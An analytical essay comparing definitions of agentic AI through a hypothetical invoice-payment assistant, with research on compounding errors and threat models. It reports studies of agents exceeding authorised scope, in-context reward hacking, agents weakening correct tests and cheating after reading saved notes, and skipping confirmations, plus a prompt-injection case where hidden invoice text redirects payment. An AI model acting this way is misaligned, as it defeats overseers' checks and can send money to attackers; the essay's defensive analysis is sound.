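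The Adapter can fairly be described as "releasing" an ability. But learning a game over hundreds of moves requires something that carries over from one call to the next, and the weights do not change between calls. The training formula also suggests that the ability depends on more than the weights, because it reinforces outputs given the inputs xₜ, and a harness builds those inputs. The weights acquire a tendency to respond well to a certain kind of record, which a different harness may never supply.

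### Why neither comparison locates autonomy

A model's propensity to exceed its scope also varies more than a single rate suggests. OpenAI based a test on a July break-in by its agents, to measure whether a model would exceed its scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The two models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's simulations.

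Both results can be correct. Astra may stay within scope in situations that resemble a known incident but go beyond its scope in others. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A propensity rate therefore describes how a model behaves in one type of situation, so a company should be wary of applying it to an invoice assistant.

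Another OpenAI test varies both the model and the system around it. It measures how often each model causes bad outcomes in computer tasks chosen to provoke them, with and without AutoReview, an automated reviewer that can refuse an action.

| | Without AutoReview | With AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Changing from Sol to Astra lowers the rate by 19.6 percentage points without AutoReview, but by only 2.5 with it. Similarly, adding AutoReview lowers the rate by 17.7 points for Sol and 0.6 for Astra. The model and the reviewer seem to prevent many of the same failures, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the safety. A company that already has a good reviewer gains less from a safer model, at least on this test, though the reviewer could fail in a way the test did not cover.

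None of these experiments measures autonomy in the ordinary sense, which concerns whether a person decides or approves. No person approves Astra's moves in either ARC Prize harness, so its autonomy stayed the same when the change of harness added 37 points to its best score. Moving Astra from C to D, by contrast, would lower the assistant's autonomy without changing the weights.

Russell and Norvig's stricter sense of autonomy, which depends on how far a system relies on its own learning, is closer to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. The games come without instructions, so a system must learn by exploring to score well. Astra learned far more than GPT-5.5 did through the same interface, which supports the view that agency is trained into the model. But Astra learned much more when the harness kept its reasoning, so the weights alone do not determine autonomy in this sense.

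If a company running C replaces Sol with Astra, the payment permissions stay the same and there is still no clerk, but the assistant can find different routes and exceed its instructions more or less often. Turning on retained reasoning can have a similar effect with the same model. The company should repeat its tests after either change, using its own tools and invoices.

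## How the accounts classify the same eight systems, and the case for dropping the labels

The six configurations of the invoice assistant can be used to test all four accounts, and an ordinary thermostat and a company chatbot are useful comparisons. The chatbot answers staff questions from company documents. Fixed code searches the files for the words in the question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so the model never chooses what to look up.

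To compare the classifications, this section uses one fixed reading of each account. The view that agentic AI means several agents excludes any single agent. The behavioural view requires that information the system produced can change a later action without a person deciding in between. For the deployment view, the table gives the OECD's grade for action autonomy, from none to high.

The trained-in view is harder to apply. Taken literally, it classifies A to F the same way, because they all use the same model. The table uses a weaker reading, in which a system is agentic if its model has learned to plan and persist on long tasks and the harness lets it do so. The table assumes the model in A to F and in the chatbot has had this training.

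| System | Several agents | Acts on its own state | Autonomy of the deployment | Trained into the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts a reply | No; one model | No; nothing happens until the clerk sends it | None; it only recommends | No; one draft leaves no room to plan |
| B: extracts fields, code pays | No; one model | No; nothing carries over between invoices | High; nobody approves payments | No; the model only fills in three fields |
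| C: tools in a loop | No; one agent | Yes; it reads the results of its own payments | High; nobody approves payments | Yes; the model plans and persists |
| D: C with a clerk | No; one agent | No, if the clerk really checks | Low; the clerk approves every call | Yes; the model makes the same requests as in C |
| E: B with saved notes | No; one model | Yes; Monday's note can change Tuesday's payment | High; nobody approves payments | No; code fixes the steps |
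| F: reader, checker, payer | Yes | Yes; the payer acts on the checker's verdict | High; nobody approves payments | Yes, if the agents choose their own steps |
| Document chatbot | No; one model | No; the user decides what to do with each answer | None; it only informs | No; code does the searching |
| Thermostat | No; one device | Yes; it responds to heat it produced | High; nobody approves | No; it has no trained model |

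A and the chatbot are not agentic on any of these readings, while F is agentic on all four. C differs from F only in the number of agents. If a developer merged F's reader, checker and payer into one loop, F would no longer be agentic on the first reading but would still be agentic on the other three.

Human approval separates system C from system D. Adding the clerk lowers the OECD grade and reverses the behavioural verdict, but does not change the trained-in verdict.

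E differs from B only in its notes, so the source of the state explains why E is agentic under the behavioural view and B is not. Neither is agentic under the trained-in view, because the model cannot choose a step. Both get a high OECD grade, although few people would call B agentic.

The thermostat gets the same four verdicts as E, so a security team could not tell the two apart from the verdicts alone. Yet a faulty thermostat can at worst overheat a room or leave it cold, while E can send money to a stranger because of a sentence it wrote the night before. Foster's requirement that an agent generate its own policies would exclude the thermostat, but probably E as well. Sceptics see results like this as a reason to stop arguing over the label.

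### An old idea under a new name

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that the new terms rename things researchers have studied for decades. The adjective "agentic" comes from psychology, where Albert Bandura used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and exercise control over their surroundings. In industry, it now usually describes software that pursues a high-level goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. Botti points out that researchers in the 1990s called such software an intelligent agent. He considers the smart home, which IBM also uses to illustrate agentic AI, to be simply a multi-agent system.

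Botti's complaint is partly practical, because developers who think the field is new may miss existing solutions. By the 1990s, researchers had concluded that agents needed a formal language for message content, a shared vocabulary, and a protocol for the kind of message, such as a question or a statement of fact. Agents built on language models mostly write to one another in ordinary prose, and Botti expects their developers to rediscover the need for more structure. In configuration F, for instance, the checker could send the payer only an invoice number and one of two fixed verdicts. A sentence planted by a supplier would then be much less likely to reach the payer than if the checker wrote a paragraph.

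The same charge appears more informally in a September 2025 discussion under Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?* One reader had once added a rule to an inventory system to reorder stock when it fell below a set level, and asked whether that had been an AI agent. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that systems that are "agentic" in this sense have existed for about as long as computers. But he also recalled that a group at Bell Labs in the early 1980s tried to build networked programs to arrange meetings, and gave up because the problem was too hard. People already wanted such programs by then, but this doesn't show that they could build them.

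Botti accepts that a language model can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, whereas older agents often had a fixed library of plans. This difference matters more for security than his argument suggests. The concept may be thirty years old, but the threat model has changed because a model that takes instructions in ordinary language is open to prompt injection. A supplier could use prompt injection to manipulate a model that reorders stock, but not a reordering rule.

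Returning to the older words would not settle the definitions either. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes Wooldridge and Jennings, who wrote in 1995 that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for their field. Some people who use the new terms also know the older research. The reference list in Sapkota and colleagues' review, for example, opens with work on multi-agent systems and social action from 1998 to 2004.

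### Agent washing

Software vendors have a commercial reason to use the label loosely. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) described "agent washing" as the rebranding of existing products, such as chatbots, assistants and scripted automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real. Its press release does not list these vendors or explain how Gartner identified them.

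Nobody can check the estimate without knowing what counts as real. Of the eight systems in the table, one is agentic if the definition requires several agents, three are agentic on the trained-in view, and four are on the behavioural view. Five would be agentic if a high OECD grade were enough.

Gartner's later publications do not settle the number. That August, Gartner (2025) used the term more narrowly, to mean calling an assistant an agent when it still depends on human input. In a September survey of IT application leaders by Gartner (2025), 75% were piloting or deploying "some form of AI agents" or had already deployed them, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. The size of the market depends on whether "agent" includes systems that are not fully autonomous.

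Gartner (2025) reported in October that 45% of marketing technology leaders with agents in pilots or production thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. This is weak evidence of relabelling, because genuine agents can also fall short. Gartner (2026) warned in May that vendors of supply chain planning software were relabelling conventional automation as agentic. Most of the agentic features it saw were for interpreting queries, making recommendations or supporting conversation. Gartner gave no new count of vendors.

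Rijo (2026), in *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots*, describes a November essay in which Palmer, a media professor and consultant, compared how seven companies use the phrase "agentic marketing". The companies disagree on whether a person signs off before an agent's work goes live. Klaviyo's definition includes the sign-off, while Amazon's guide leaves it out. The head of the advertising industry's technical standards body praised the essay and said that his organisation also sees "APIs being relabeled as agents" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). The essay's only market figures are still those from June 2025. Palmer did not test any product against his own questions, so the essay is stronger evidence of disagreement over terms than of false claims.

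Macdonald (2026), in *Your customers don't just want an agent. They want agents*, reports on a study of 1,014 software buyers. Calling a product an "AI agent" did not increase their interest, but describing it as a team of agents increased it by 6.3 percentage points. This is one study in a marketing newsletter, and it measured stated interest rather than purchases. If the result holds up, it is a problem for any definition that requires several agents, because a vendor could divide one prompt into three named roles and gain both the label and the extra interest.

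Relabelling alone is a poor reason to abandon a word. When sellers pass off cheap oil as extra virgin olive oil, the sensible response is to enforce the standard for that term, but "agentic" has no standard to enforce.

### Boundaries that the observer draws

A more fundamental objection is that no standard could fully settle the matter, because whether something is an agent depends partly on how an observer describes it. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. This works even for a thermostat, which can be described as wanting the room to be at 20°C and believing that it is colder.

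Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about agency in reinforcement learning in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can judge each condition only after making a choice that the system does not determine. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

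The effect of the boundary is easiest to see in the invoice assistant. If the company draws D's boundary around the model and harness, the clerk who approves every payment is outside it. If the boundary includes the whole accounts department, the clerk is inside, and D pays suppliers without outside approval. The source of an action also depends on which causes the observer includes. In B, the payment code looks like the source until the observer includes the model's three fields.

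Goals are harder to pin down. Abel and colleagues note that someone could say a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the room to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose the reward R is zero for every action a in every state s. Then the expected total reward of any policy π, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ, is

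V^π(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = 0

Every policy is therefore optimal for this reward. Someone who observes only the system's behaviour can't rule out that it has no preferences, unless they add an assumption such as a bias towards simple explanations.

Whether a system counts as adaptive depends on what the observer treats as a change. A fixed policy looks adaptive because it gives different outputs for different inputs, but its output for any given input never changes. Foster had a similar difficulty deciding whether a language model with frozen weights generates policies or only executes one.

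Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and that they have neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. Even if they are right, that doesn't make every answer equally good. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are correct and measurable. A defender also has a reason to choose one frame over another. If the company wants to know whether the assistant can send money without a check, it has to draw the boundary between the assistant and the clerk, because a boundary around the whole department would hide the answer.

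Dennett thought that the intentional stance picks out real patterns, so it does not depend only on the observer. *The intentional stance* gives the example of Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. If they never treated people as having beliefs and desires, they would still miss these patterns, which Dennett calls "something perfectly objective".

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that such a description is worth having when no single mechanical explanation covers all the behaviour. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and saying that it wants food covers them all. The thermostat therefore seems a poor candidate, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. C is a better candidate because it may search under a supplier's former name, send an email or wait for a reply, and "trying to settle the invoice"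 explains all of these better than any short rule.

This is a principled reason to treat C and the thermostat differently, but it ranks systems by how useful it is to describe them as having goals, not by how dangerous they are. E can pay the wrong person even though an engineer can understand it quite well as two fixed steps and a file.

### Recording the properties instead

If people can't agree on the label, a company could drop it and record the four facts the label was supposed to convey: who chooses the next step, what state persists, what authority the system holds, and who approves its actions.

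| Property | C | D | E | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The model | The model | Fixed code | A fixed rule |
| What state persists | The record of the current invoice | The record of the current invoice | Free-text notes on suppliers | The set temperature |
| What authority the system holds | Order lookup, messages, payments | Order lookup, messages, payments | Payment to any account the model enters | Switching the heating |
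| Who approves | Nobody | The clerk, for every call | Nobody | Nobody |

The record separates E from the thermostat by what each stores and by what each can change. For C and D, it covers authority as well as approval, whereas the trained-in verdict is the same for both systems and the OECD grade does not cover authority.

Some buyers already ask for this kind of information. In IT Brew's *How to define an AI agent*, Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, wants to know what an agent has access to and how its developers built it. Palmer, as Rijo reports, also asks four questions: who decides the steps, who approves the actions, whether the system learns and whom it works for. The four-entry record doesn't cover the last question, but the answer could matter. If a payments firm supplies the invoice assistant and earns a fee on every transfer, the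 assistant might favour paying at once over asking the supplier for a credit note.

The record for C also needs the model version and the results of the company's own tests. Without them, it would stay the same if the company replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, although tests found large differences in how often these models exceeded their scope. The record for F also needs to show which agents can send messages to which others. With these additions, the record covers the variables behind all four accounts.

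A short record can still mislead. "The clerk approves every call" would be a correct entry for D even if the clerk never read the requests. A better entry would state what the clerk sees, how many requests he handles, and how many planted false requests he catches.

Vendors can misstate properties as well as misuse labels, but a specific claim is easier to disprove. Mondaq's *AI-washing Legal Risk* warns that if a company calls its product agentic or autonomous while staff routinely check outputs and make the important decisions, the claim may be false. D's vendor could argue for much longer about whether D is "agentic" than about whether a clerk approves payments.

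### What still needs a category

The reply to the sceptics is that law, procurement and incident reporting cannot work with descriptions alone. A law has to specify which systems carry a duty, and full descriptions produce too many kinds of system. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* grades systems on five dimensions, with three levels in each, which allows

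3⁵ = 243

different profiles. No legislature is going to write a rule for each one.

The paper therefore keeps the word "agent" and adds a threshold. To qualify, a system must have lasting effects, persistent state and goals that it pursues through several steps. A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, although it does not improve with experience. Language models with tools are borderline because their classification depends on how developers have connected the tools. The paper notes that two systems with similar architectures can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold. A regulator could use this threshold, but would have to examine each deployment and would end up recording most of the properties anyway.

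Lawyers have long worked with the word "agent" despite disputes over its meaning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Lord Herschell, a British judge, who complained in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused". According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, then lists common features such as planning and acting over several steps. That is enough for guidance, but a law with penalties needs a more precise definition, because a company has to be able to tell in advance whether it is covered.

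Buyers need the category less. *Defining AI Agents* cites research by Shome and colleagues (2026), who found that some users of agents misunderstood when they had to take over. Some also hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go. A clear statement of what the agent could do without approval might have helped them, whereas the word "agentic" on a product page would not have. A buyer who asks every vendor the same questions and tests the answers can largely do without the label.

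Analysts need categories to count incidents, but they don't have to fix them in advance. Suppose two companies each lose money because of a bad note in configuration E. One reports an agentic AI incident and the other reports a software fault, so a register that stores only labels counts one agentic incident. If both companies report the properties, analysts can apply any definition to the same records and recount when the definition changes.

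A legal category can be built from these properties, though someone still has to choose the thresholds. A regulator worried about fraud could cover every system in which a model's output can move money without a person approving the payment. That rule would include B, C, E and F and exclude A, D, the chatbot and the thermostat. None of the four accounts produces this grouping. A regulator worried about confidential data would cover a different set of systems, and might start with the chatbot because it reads the company's files. Neither rule needs a definition of an agent, but the fraud rule needs a definition of approval, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by sending D's clerk four hundred requests a day.

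## What happens to errors when a system acts on its own output

A fraud rule for unapproved payments would cover both configurations B and E, but a mistake can last much longer in E because a wrong account number can stay in its notes from one night to the next. Companies often test a model one question at a time, so they need to know whether a good score on single answers predicts how well the model will work from its own earlier output.

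### One hundred steps at 99%

The simplest prediction treats the steps as independent. If each of N steps succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, the chance that all of them succeed is pᴺ. For 100 steps at 99% reliability, that is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete only 36.6% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) stresses the encouraging side of the same arithmetic. With per-step accuracy p, the chance of a flawless run falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the 50% point from 69 steps to 693.

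*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this formula as only a baseline because real steps depend on one another, which can help or hurt. Configuration C might copy an amount wrongly at step 3, then see a different amount in the order at step 7 and correct the error, so the task succeeds despite a failed step. Or it might wrongly record that a supplier is verified and skip every later check, so one mistake leads to several.

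Even an accurate average of reliability per step is a poor guide to how whole runs will go. If every run of 100 steps contains exactly one mistake, the average is 99% and no run is flawless. If one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, the average is still 99%, but 99% of runs are flawless. A test of single answers is even less informative, because it measures only the first step, before the record contains any mistakes.

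### Copying an expert who never gets lost

The classic theory of compounding error comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the learner's extra mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a company trained an assistant on the past work of a careful clerk. The assistant would learn how he dealt with files that were in order, but it would have no example of what to do after paying the wrong supplier, because he never did that.

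An informal version of the argument, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out, has four steps:

1. Let T be the number of steps, and ε the chance of a mistake in the kinds of situation the expert met.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is then at most ε.
3. In the worst case, the learner is lost from that point and gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 costs T mistakes, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on.
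4. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding them up gives the expected number of mistakes, which is at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound εT² is 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes. (The sum before the last simplification is 5.05.) Doubling the number of steps raises the bound to 40.

The remedy is to train the learner on situations it has caused. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, the expert says what he would have done in each situation the learner got into, and the learner trains again on the enlarged set of examples. If its error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself, the expected extra cost is at most

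uTε

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a mistake costs only itself, u is 1 and the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Doubling the length only doubles it.

The value of u depends partly on the learner's surroundings, so the same trained component can have very different guarantees in two companies. If the bank can recall a payment, an expert can quickly repair a mistake and u is small. If it can't, u may be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

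Both figures are upper limits. Errors do grow quadratically in some tasks, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recorded examples can avoid this. Its analysis uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner for giving a low probability to what the expert did and is the usual loss for training language models. With this loss, growth is linear if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner uses one policy throughout the task. If the expert's choices vary at random, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. This theory is a reason to test a looped system on its own mistakes, but it can't be used to predict how bad the result will be for a particular language model.

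### A model's own mistakes in its context

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect with a task simple enough that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain a failure. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

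Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not count again. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on, possibly because the prompt was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

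Both causes lowered accuracy. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though larger models lost less and the largest stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and making the model larger did not solve this. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

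Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, behaved differently. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation, in which case the improvement comes from the weights. Or removing their old thinking from the prompt may have helped them approach each turn afresh, in which case it comes partly from the harness. Models without thinking also became more accurate when the harness kept only the most recent turns in the prompt. That works for a running total but would be risky for C, which may need an email from the beginning of the task.

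Telling a model to recheck its earlier work was less effective. It helped some models in early turns, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes while rechecking.

The running total is an artificial task. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar effect in more varied work. Wrong answers were put into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, and left uncorrected. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper reports performance drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The exact sizes may not carry over, because the mathematics test had only 43 problems and the coding test used problems that each model had already failed once. Gemini could think for up to 2,048 tokens, which suggests that a limited amount of thinking is not always enough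 to prevent the drop. Training also helped here. Adding artificial mistakes to the conversations used in reinforcement learning improved performance in bad contexts by 43–60% over ordinary reinforcement learning. Like DAgger, this prepares a model for situations that follow a mistake.

### Which part of the work fails

An overall error rate can hide a failure in one part of the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. The model's own answers stayed in the prompt. Serval repeated the task 20 times.

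Error rates for adding and copying stayed fairly steady. Errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the hardest duplicates, which repeated a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, could only appear late. An invoice assistant that makes this kind of error could pay a bill twice or reject a valid one. Testing it on single invoices could not reveal the problem, because there would be no earlier invoices to compare against.

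The model kept a perfect running count for 8,000 steps until Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count then went wrong in all 20 runs, though the arithmetic hardly changed. In another experiment, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's past answers, and the model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When each new message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

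A harness could supply such a reminder, because ordinary code can count invoices without error. The experiment tested only one small model without reasoning, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of a current product. But it does show that a wrong value can persist even when the model can do the arithmetic, and that software outside the model can correct it.

Removing a mistake from the record does not always prevent a system from repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call immediately after seeing it fail. The failed call stays in the context, where the model can copy it despite the error message that follows. Deleting the failed call restores the context that produced it, so a model without random sampling will make the same call again. The context has to change in some other way. If C looks up an order under the wrong supplier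 name, for example, the harness could remove the failed request and add a list of valid names.

### Do longer agent runs show the same pattern?

Agents that use real tools seem to do worse as a run goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. Earlier mistakes may have caused this decline, but the later steps may also have been harder.

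*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks are about four times as long and failures are independent, it should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that persist, but average success did not keep falling as tasks got longer. Across the ten models, it fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. Three models still succeeded on at least 79% of the very long tasks.

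The paper also treats a rise in early failures as a sign that errors cause more errors. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. This seems to be better evidence that the long tasks were harder from the beginning, since mistakes had little time to build up.

It is fairer to compare runs of the same model on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Wang and colleagues report that when a tool call in these runs departed from the usual successful route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. Task difficulty can't explain this, because the task was the same each time. But a departure is not necessarily an error, because the agent may have found another way to do the task.

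### Finding the way back

Recovery can matter as much as the error rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If nothing repairs contaminated runs, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run, about 60% survive. The chance of making a mistake is the same in both cases, so a test that measured only that chance would miss most of the difference.

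The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest that repairing errors is often the weak point. They had Claude read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and record where each error began. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed. The analysis also depends on Claude's judgement, although every entry had to cite a step that a reader could check.

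Models are not especially good at that kind of judgement. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six models tried to identify the exact step at which a run went wrong. Their best result was 63.2% on short scientific tasks but 26.8% on long software tasks. Judging whether a run contained any error was much easier. A reviewer model might therefore help stop C before a payment even if it can't identify which earlier step to repair.

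A more accurate model may not correct a larger share of its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. One proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. These are old models, and the stronger one still made far fewer errors overall, but the result is a reason to measure self-correction separately from accuracy.

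Returning an agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Restoring the agent's memory also doesn't reverse a payment, such as a duplicate that C sends because the bank's confirmation got lost. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which attaching a unique key to every write, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The harness has to store that key, because a model that composes the request again may word it differently.

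In configuration F, recovery also depends on how the agents connect. Wang and colleagues describe a study that put faults into messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Systems in which agents communicated as equals still completed 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies, because another route preserved the evidence. The payer in F has no other route to the evidence if it receives only the checker's verdict.

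### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

A loop can make behaviour worse without any factual mistake. One way this happens is reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes how this can occur while a system is running, with no change to the weights. In the paper's example, an agent tries to increase engagement on Twitter and keeps its earlier posts in its context. As it revises them, the posts become more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity, a trend that testing a single post would miss.

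Saved notes can have a similar effect across tasks. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) compared six frontier models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, with and without memory from earlier sessions. In one experiment, an agent repaired software tests that were out of date and wrote notes about it. Agents given those notes later weakened correct tests that had caught broken safeguards. The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, where a system can pass the coding tasks only by cheating, and the increase was larger for the stronger Sonnet and Opus models.

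In another experiment, users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding tasks. The agents then skipped both confirmation and checking in high-stakes simulated tasks. Liang and colleagues point out that the original interactions were harmless. If E noted that the company doesn't want questions about a €20 difference, the note would be true, but the model might apply it to a difference of €20,000. Checking the notes for false statements would not catch this, so each note also needs a record of the cases it was meant for.

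### What METR's time horizons can show

Estimates from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provide a rough check on the idea of a constant failure rate. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary report.

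If the model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, its chance of success on a task of t hours would be

P(t) = 2^(−t/16)

This gives 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5.15 hours. The reported 80% figure is much lower. Compounding errors should have the opposite effect. If the failure rate rises as a task goes on, short tasks are relatively safe and long ones much less so, which moves the 80% point closer to the 50% point.

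| Failure rate during a task | Length at which 80% succeed, if 50% succeed at 16 hours |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to time | About 9 hours 5 minutes |
| Constant | About 5 hours 9 minutes |
| Reported for Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours 6 minutes |

Taken at face value, the reported figures mean that success declines more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. But the tasks also differ in kind, so this doesn't show that the model becomes more reliable as it works. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some short tasks may therefore be beyond a model while some long ones suit it well, which would flatten the curve even if errors compound within every task.

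The measure has other limits. METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements. It also warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 9.6 hours, a constant failure rate would fit the 80% figure exactly. If it were longer than 16 hours, the gap would be wider. An hour of human work also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of model steps. The two figures cast doubt on one constant failure rate for all tasks, but they can't show what happens after a mistake.

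A company also cannot apply the horizon directly to its invoices. METR (2026) reported in a January note that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. METR also would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. C starts fresh with each invoice, so its invoices are like those problems, and the company can estimate its losses from the error rate per invoice. E's payments depend on notes from earlier nights, so the company would also need to know how long a wrong note persists and how many payments it affects.

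## How the threat model changes from output to action to stored state

An attacker can also plant a wrong note in configuration E. Suppose the invoice with hidden white text is a copy of a real supplier's invoice. The visible page shows the correct account number, but the hidden text tells the model to pay the attacker's account. If the model always obeys the hidden text, the damage depends on the rest of the system.

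| Configuration | What the attack can reach | Where it can stop | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drafts a reply | The wording of one reply | At the clerk, before he sends it | The clerk, who can see both the invoice and the draft |
| B: extracts fields, code pays | One payment | In the payment code, if it checks the account | The supplier, when its money does not arrive |
| C: tools in a loop | Any order record, message or payment within reach of its tools | In the limits on each tool | Someone who reads the logs |
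| D: C with a clerk | The same as C, but only through requests the clerk approves | At the clerk, for every request | The clerk, if he checks the account number |
| E: B with saved notes | Tonight's payment and any later payment that the notes affect | In the payment code, or when someone corrects the notes | Someone who compares the notes with the supplier's records |
| F: reader, checker, payer | The payer's access to the bank, through the other agents' messages | At the checker, or in the format of the messages | Someone who traces the messages back to the invoice |

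### Harm that does not wait for a person

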